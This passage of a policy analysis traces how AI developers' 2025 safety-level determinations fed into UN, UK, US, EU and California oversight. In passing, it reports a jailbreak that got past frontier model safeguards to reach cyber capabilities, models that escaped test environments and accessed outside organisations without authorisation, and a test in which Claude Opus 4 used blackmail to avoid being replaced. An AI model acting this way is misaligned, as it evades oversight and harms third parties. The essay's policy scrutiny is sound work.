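The Panel must have known about the four determinations. Bengio chaired both the Panel and the International AI Safety Report, and the Panel cites the Report's October 2025 update, which cites all four by name. The Panel uses the update only to support a remark that advanced models might help private actors with "biological or other threats", and wrongly describes it as one of several "evaluation standards". The likely reason for the omission is the breadth of the Panel's work, which covers farming, schools, labour markets, languages and children's rights as well as security, and gives biological misuse only a few lines.

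Most of those lines are in a list of subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The Panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". The companies took a similar position in 2025, but they treated the uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, whereas the Panel records it as a gap in research and attaches no consequence to it.

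The Panel covers cyberattacks much more fully, and here it names a developer and a model. A two-page box describes flaws that Mythos and similar models found within weeks of testing, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. On CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The box reports that developers restricted the release of these models because so much was at stake, but it doesn't mention a framework, a threshold or a level.

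The Firefox figures are harder to dismiss than a developer's score on its own test because they come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and had to fix the flaws. The Panel has no laboratory and ran no tests, so it could not replace the developers' determinations with its own. It says that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

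### What government laboratories measured

The British government has tested models itself since November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of this work. It came out on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), after all the 2025 determinations and before the second International AI Safety Report.

The AI Security Institute asked models questions in biology and chemistry and compared their answers with those of people who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Leading models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. The institute cautions that knowledge is far from enough to match the help a researcher with a doctorate gives in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols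 and work out why an experiment has failed. It reports considerable progress on both.

The cyber tasks were graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Some models also completed tasks that would ordinarily require ten years of experience.

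These measurements compare models with human specialists and don't depend on the safety level a company assigned to its model. The institute would have obtained the same scores if Anthropic had never activated ASL-3.

The UK AI Security Institute's results also cannot confirm or refute a developer's finding about a particular model. The institute tested more than 30 models but presents aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Hyperight notes that the models are unnamed. There are therefore no separate scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to help show whether only Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. The results do provide independent support, which is otherwise scarce, for the general trend that worried the developers.

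In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models for national security risks before release, as The Machine Herald (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such arrangements. The agreements also allow CAISI to keep assessing models after release.

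With this access, American officials no longer have to rely on a company's own test results. The public benefits less, because the agreements cover who may examine a model and when, but do not provide a biology or cyber score that an outsider could compare with a developer's determination.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a direct test of whether beginners with an AI model can do the physical work, which question-and-answer tests and graded plans do not show. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study ran from June to August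 2025, the same months in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their determinations.

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.62.

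The study by Hong and colleagues is the best available evidence against the fear behind the 2025 determinations, at least as it concerns novices. The researchers found no advantage in laboratory work comparable to the one Claude Opus 4 had given people writing plans in Anthropic's trial. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had expected a similar result.

These results do not show that the companies were wrong. "Could not rule out" described what Anthropic knew in May 2025, before the trial had begun, so no later result can make that statement false. Even with these results, Anthropic probably could not have ruled the danger out with confidence. Only about one participant in seventeen completed the core tasks, so the trial had little power to detect a modest change in that rate, and the estimated range for a typical task includes a more than twofold improvement.

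The trial is most relevant to OpenAI's High level, because the other two companies did not define their thresholds in terms of novices. The trial's results make it less likely that OpenAI's models had reached that level.

A reasonable reading is that, for beginners in a laboratory, the determinations were more cautious than the capabilities of mid-2025 models turned out to require. A rule that applies safeguards before the evidence is in can be expected to do this sometimes. The finding does not show how much Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the models at issue in the summer of 2026, would help a novice, because they came out about a year after the trial ended.

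### Two American restrictions in June 2026

Until 2026, the decision to release a new American model rested mainly with its developer. In June of that year, the US government limited access to new models from two companies within two weeks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

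The letter's legal grounds were a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters account of the letter that mentions China and Russia in connection with the second ground. Neither ground involves a company's framework or a level in it.

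The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak. According to press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticises the letter for giving no specifics, but says the company also understands the reason to be a jailbreak. Anthropic had examined a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without one.

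Everybody agreed that Fable 5 needed strong safeguards but disagreed over how well they had to work, a part of the company's system that a capability threshold does not cover. Anthropic's standard was that nobody should have found a universal jailbreak, and it reported that testers had failed to find one in thousands of hours. It believes that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. If Anthropic understood the government correctly, it thought a narrow jailbreak was enough to justify a recall when the capability behind it was this strong.

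Mayer Brown considers that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for its worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order met none of those conditions.

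On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reported the return of both models the next day.

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to security concerns and calls it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had shown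 officials what the models could do before the launch and was starting with a limited preview "at their request".

The limits had ended by 8 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as the lifting of restrictions, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely the companies' decision. That is hard to reconcile with what had happened to Anthropic, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products may not feel free to refuse a request.

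No public account attributes either restriction to a developer's determination. The government acted against Anthropic after a report that safeguards had failed, and it approached OpenAI after a preview of what the new model could do. Information from the companies clearly mattered, since Anthropic had itself publicised how good Mythos was at finding vulnerabilities and OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6. But officials used this as information about capability and decided for themselves how to respond. Both episodes concerned cyberattacks, and the biological risk that had led to the precautions of 2025 played no visible part in them.

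### A federal threshold that outsiders cannot read

The restrictions were improvised, but an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June was meant to lead to a more regular system. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

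The order moves the threshold, the test and the decision about each model from the developer to the government.

| | Developers' frameworks in 2025 | Federal framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | Three federal agencies |
| Which danger it covers | Several, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Who decides whether a model has reached it | The developer | The director of the NSA |
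| What follows | Stronger safeguards | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Can the public read the threshold | Yes | No |

Officials finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies could have brought ideas from their own policies into the federal text through those comments, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did because the administration decided not to publish the text. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie, or which partners get early access.

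Leaked details suggest that the threshold is vague. People briefed at White House meetings told Axios that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the text doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August also reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This exception would be strange if the danger lay only in what a model can do, because, as the UN panel points out, developers of open models cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release.

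The rationale for secrecy is that a published cyber benchmark could show attackers what the government can measure, and that developers could train their models to do well on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the NSA director's decisions as they can check a company's. Anyone can read Anthropic's threshold, for example, compare it with the test results in the system card and argue that the company misjudged Claude Opus 4. In June, Mayer Brown suggested a compromise in which the Commerce Department, once it has worked out which technical features concern it, could publish them as an export control category, giving every developer the same understanding of the threshold.

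## The EU Code of Practice: company thresholds turned into required risk tiers

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice lets each company write its own thresholds, but the company has to explain to a regulator how it set them and why it considers its models acceptable. The American framework of August 2026 instead moved the threshold from the developers to three federal agencies, and the administration kept it secret.

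The AI Act, an EU law that entered into force in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet this requirement. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it a voluntary tool and reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as adequate. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

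A company that signs the Code can still be challenged over its compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". It is the only one of the Code's three chapters that deals with dangerous capabilities, and it covers only models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the chapter's three working groups while also leading the International AI Safety Report.

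### Computing power decides which models count

A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In practice, the Act relies mainly on a computing threshold and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (elementary calculations). *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that the Commission may also designate a model based on its capabilities.

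The presumption does not depend on the developer's own assessment of a model. A model above the threshold is covered even if its developer considers it harmless. If a developer warns about a smaller model, that model is covered only if the Commission decides to designate it, though the Commission could treat the warning as a reason to do so.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups were unhappy with the number for another reason. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They feared that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They asked the Commission to consider raising the number, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and adding criteria related to capability. They did not propose using the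 companies' own thresholds for this purpose.

The same statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's "Claude 4 Opus" and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. The chairs chose them as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, not because of Anthropic's ASL-3 decision. The three models have no common finding about biological weapons, since OpenAI had not classed o3 as High and Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned cyberattacks.

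The list helps date the chairs' statement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, so the chairs finished the statement after that day and knew about the model. Very probably they also knew about ASL-3, which Anthropic had announced at the same time. The Code therefore passes the first check for use of a determination, at least for Anthropic. It fails the second because the chapter could have read the same if Anthropic had released the model under its ordinary safeguards.

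### From a framework to a risk tier

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier safety framework. The framework must set out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need at each level of risk, and at which points in a model's development it will run quick additional tests. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must review the framework at least every twelve months and give each update a version number and a list of changes with reasons.

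The Code (Samwald et al.) then requires the company to look for systemic risks of any kind from its model. It must always consider four: CBRN weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the company has to imagine scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a range of percentages and a sum in euros, but a word such as "moderate" is also enough. Bengio and colleagues later criticised companies for leaving their risk thresholds implicit. The Code only partly addresses that criticism, because it requires an estimate of harm but not a number.

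The Code's systemic risk tiers are the part closest to the companies' capability thresholds. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, a company must define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks in terms of model capabilities. It may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's CCL could each serve as a tier with little rewriting, if the company can show how to measure it.

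The rule about an unreached tier ensures that a framework always has a further point at which a stronger model would call for stronger safeguards. If a company had a single tier for biological weapons and its newest model reached it, the company would have to write another. Anthropic would have met this requirement for Claude Opus 4, because it had ruled out the next level, ASL-4. A company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and to justify the estimate.

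The wording does not stop a company from setting its tiers very high. A company could meet the minimum of one unreached tier by setting a single tier that no foreseeable model would reach, and it would never have to announce anything. Two other provisions make this harder, since the company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks.

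This definition could give the 2025 determinations some legal weight, even though it does not mention them. If the leading developers add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger, the AI Office could ask another signatory why it does not. The Code also requires each company to consider relevant information about similar models, including those made by others. A competitor whose model has similar abilities to Claude Opus 4 could therefore have to consider the published decision about that model. Both uses of the Code depend on how the AI Office interprets it, and the Office has not publicly applied it in either way.

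### Acceptable risk and the safety margin

A company may release a model that reaches a risk tier, but only if it finds the model's risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise, it must restrict, postpone or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The company must also find the risks acceptable to develop a model or use it internally.

The comparison must include a safety margin. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the margin should cover the possibility that a model improves after testing, that the tests miss some of its capabilities, or that users bypass its safeguards. Anthropic in effect applied such a margin to Claude Opus 4 when it declined to rely on an uplift result just below its own limit.

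The Code also requires action when a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This matches the forward-looking reasons that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025. Signatories cannot wait for certainty, as they could under a pure if-then rule. However, the Code never uses the idea of a precautionary determination and does not specify how large the margin should be.

| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
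|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Which other risks are systemic |
| Tiers | Measurable, defined by capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier lies |
| Safety margin | It must cover uncertain tests, later improvements and failing safeguards | How large it is |
| Release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
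| Report | To the AI Office by the time of release | The argument that the risks are acceptable |

On the scale used here, this is a clear case of "format adopted", but the security rules show that the drafters did not simply copy one company's policy. Each signatory must say which potential thieves it wants to protect its model from. The list must include insiders, which the glossary defines to include senior managers and senior researchers. The Code has no exception for sophisticated insiders, whereas Anthropic had added one to its ASL-3 standard in May 2025.

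### The Model Report

Before 2025, developers could choose how much detail to give when they announced a determination about a model's capabilities. A signatory to the Code must now give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still provide an interim version with the main reasons for release when it places the model on the market.

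The company must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under what conditions its explanation would no longer hold. It must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it obtained and scored them, and include any existing comparison with human results. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the scores for themselves. The report also covers the safeguards and their weaknesses, the conclusions of outside evaluators, and the company's plans for the model over the next six months.

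This is much more than the public received in 2025. A Model Report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, would have to contain the test figures missing from Google DeepMind's model card. The Code allows redactions only where national security law requires them. That exception could apply to Anthropic's nuclear and radiological tests, which a US government agency runs.

The AI Office does not approve the model. It may receive the report on the day the public gets access, after the company has decided that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must update any report sooner if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning.

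The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. EU confidentiality rules protect what it sends to the AI Office. An AI Office official could therefore read a detailed argument about whether a model had reached a tier, while outsiders still depended on the system card the company chose to publish.

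### When an older model's assessment can serve for a new one

Many new models differ little from earlier ones, and the Code reduces the work for those it calls "similarly safe or safer". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. It must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick tests of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the danger. The company must also know of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier.

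The older model is called the safe reference model. It qualifies if it went through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, or if it was on the market before the Code's publication. The company must also know the model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was on the market seven weeks before publication, so it meets the date condition and could be a safe reference model for CBRN risk without ever having had a Model Report. "Safe" means that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place, so the term can apply to Opus 4 even though its developer could not rule out that it had reached a bioweapons threshold. A new model of equal ability without comparable safeguards would fail the comparison.

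A company's risk determination and the Code's comparison between models can lead to different conclusions. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High but had not done so with o3, although the two models' biology results were broadly similar. Judged on those results alone, gpt-5-thinking might have passed as similarly safe. The Code's requirement about general ability would probably have prevented this, because a company rarely releases a successor that is no better overall.

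A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk, and if it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still submit a Model Report that justifies the comparison. The Code appears to guard against small differences building up over successive comparisons, since a model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process and so should not become a reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Until then, a mistake in the reference model's assessment affects every model that relies on it.

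### How close the CBRN wording comes

The Code describes CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The description covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it.

The part about barriers to entry resembles all three companies' thresholds, which concern help for people with little training or few resources. But the Code does not specify who must receive the help, how much they must get, or what they would have had without the model. The part about impact is broader than the companies' thresholds because it also covers a skilled group that could already build a weapon and uses a model to build a more harmful one. OpenAI's 2024 finding about o1's help to experts would be relevant to this part.

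This passage specifies which danger a company should assess, but the company writes the test, so nobody could use the passage to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. It therefore does not qualify as "criterion mirrored", even though it covers much of the same subject as CBRN-3 and the High level.

The drafters also had a source older than the 2025 determinations: recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law. The recital already mentions lower barriers to entry for weapons development, and the chapter refers to it and to international approaches for its list of risks. The announcement of the Code, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, includes the same idea.

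### What was already there before Claude Opus 4

The drafters published earlier versions of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All three came out before any of the four determinations. OpenAI's first High determination came a week after the final text, so only Anthropic's decision could have changed the Code, in the seven weeks between that decision on 22 May and the final text on 10 July.

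The main structure was in place by March. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter, and made those on reporting more precise. It left out key performance indicators, which could have given officials a common measure of how well each signatory met its commitments, and indicated that the final version would not include them either.

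*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily. The draft and the companies' policies dealt with the same activities. This overlap supports the view that the format came from practices that predated Claude Opus 4, but it does not prove that the draft was based on the companies' policies.

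The safety margin need not have come from Anthropic's announcement, although it is the provision most likely to remind readers of it, since both deal with tests that cannot rule out a danger. The problem was already well known, including to Bengio, whose January 2025 report had warned of it, so the drafters had good reason to allow for uncertainty without waiting for a company to encounter the problem. Changes in the wording between March and July would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because providers, civil society groups and independent experts were all commenting on the drafts.

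### Signatures and voluntary cooperation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and as of January 2026 the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The AI Act's duties apply to all these companies if their models are covered, whether or not they signed.

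The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further with a model because competitors have released potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company with such a clause could reach a risk tier and still proceed by arguing that the danger already existed elsewhere.

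Until August 2026 the Commission depended largely on companies' cooperation, including for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported on 4 May that Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks. But the Commission spent weeks trying to get access to the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office. The EU's cybersecurity agency later began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the arrangement as voluntary and says it took five months.

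The Commission clearly used information from a developer in this case, because a briefing about capabilities gives officials part of what a determination contains. The information concerned a cyber danger, and there is no sign that a level in Anthropic's framework prompted the contact.

### What changed in August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now require information, evaluate models and restrict their availability, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office may test a model itself if a company's information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk. To run these tests, it can demand access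 to the model, including its source code. Officials could use these powers to check a developer's claim that a model is below a risk tier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that such requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation.

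The first cases to attract wide attention concerned models that had escaped their test environments. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Euronews article raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers have argued that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

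The Scientific Panel contributed questions for the companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions start from incidents and concern loss of control, so a company could answer all of them without mentioning the biological thresholds of 2025.

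The Commission's public documents on the Code and its enforcement do not refer to those determinations either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes CBRN incidents among the risks providers must address, but it mentions no developer's safety level or alert. The November account of the Scientific Panel reports that its members discussed the scope of their first work on CBRN risks, but it cites no company's finding. The AI Office may know much more from Model Reports and answers to its questions. On the public record, the grade for the Commission's practice is "no trace".

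Officials' ability to check what companies send them depends partly on staffing. The chairs of the Code had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people were working on AI safety in 2026, before the enforcement powers began. In November, three civil society organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the means to verify companies' claims, including their test results. The European Commission has said it will help establish an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which would support the AI Office and strengthen third-party assessment.

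## California's SB 53: from an expert report to a statute that names no model

California's lawmakers had a better chance than Europe's to use the companies' findings. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after the last of the four determinations, and the legislature had an official expert report that discussed the first of them by name. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, this was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The law mentions no company, model or finding. The drafts and committee papers show at what stage the findings were left out.

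### An expert report that cites Claude Opus 4

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead the work. Their group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 between those dates.

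Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence of CBRN weapons risks "for novices" had grown since the March draft. They relied on the companies' own reporting, which they said showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". They quoted Anthropic's February warning of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, gave the wording of the ASL-3 threshold, and reported that Anthropic had since added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also quoted Google's cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

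This is a citation by name on the scale used here. It came less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement and four months before the International AI Safety Report's first update. It also passes both checks for use of a determination.

The sentence contains a slip, however. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic added the safeguards because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which literally means that the company acted because the safeguards might be unnecessary. Anthropic added them because they might be necessary. The context makes the intended meaning clear, but the slip shows how easily a one-sentence summary can misstate a precautionary decision.

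The passage also treats different kinds of statements as one trend. Google's alert concerned cyberattacks, and OpenAI's warning repeated a forecast about future models from an earlier system card. Anthropic's decision was partly about readiness. It was the only new determination among the statements about biology, and it recorded uncertainty about a model, which the report treated as a jump in capability.

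Bommasani and colleagues use these findings to show that the danger is growing and that officials need better evidence, but they base their case for the remedy, which they call "trust but verify", largely on history, such as the tobacco companies' concealment of research on smoking. They recommend that companies disclose more about their testing, that outsiders check it, and that the law protect whistleblowers, but they endorse no particular bill. They note that many developers have published frameworks with thresholds, and say it is too early to tell whether these will lead to real accountability.

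### July 2025: company statements as a reason to require thresholds

SB 53 long consisted only of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page in the news organisation's legislative database. In July, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added a duty to publish safety policies. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed the change on 9 July and credited the experts' recommendations. The change came about seven weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 and three weeks after the expert report.

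The bill's first version after this change required developers to describe their tests and safeguards but did not mention thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) thought this was a gap. Its analysis for a hearing on 16 July quoted Google's cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning, both taken from the expert report. The committee observed that both companies had used thresholds to describe their models, and it reasoned that the public would learn more if every large developer had to disclose its own thresholds. Wiener agreed to amend the bill.

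This is the clearest case in the record of a company's statement about a model helping to change proposed legal text. The committee used the statements as examples of a useful way to report, not as proof that the models were dangerous.

The committee left out Anthropic's decision, although the expert report describes it in the sentence before the quotation about Gemini. It cited the system card for Claude Opus 4, but for an experiment in which the model used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The committee's evidence on biological weapons was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2023, in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Anthropic's trial would have been stronger evidence, because it had a comparison group and tested a much newer model.

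The committee's second reason for disclosing thresholds was that outside experts could test models against them and verify the companies' reports. Repeating the companies' tests would require special access, because Anthropic and OpenAI removed safeguards that an outsider with an ordinary account would still face. Without that access, outsiders could still use a published threshold to question a company's reasoning.

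### The reporting duty that disappeared

The July amendments would have given determinations a legal role. They added a new kind of "critical safety incident", in which a model reaches one of its developer's thresholds for the first time. The developer would have had 15 days to report this to California's Attorney General. The developer would also have had to state publicly whether each new model had reached a threshold and what the developer had done as a result.

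The day after the hearing, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. The new duty probably would not have covered even this decision, because the amendment applied to "attaining" a threshold and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached one. Anthropic could have said the same about Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's alerts came closer to being covered, but the company could have argued that an early warning line is not yet a threshold for a dangerous capability. To cover the 2025 decisions, the law would have needed to mention models that a developer treats as if they had reached a threshold. Without those words, it would also have given companies a reason to call every future determination precautionary.

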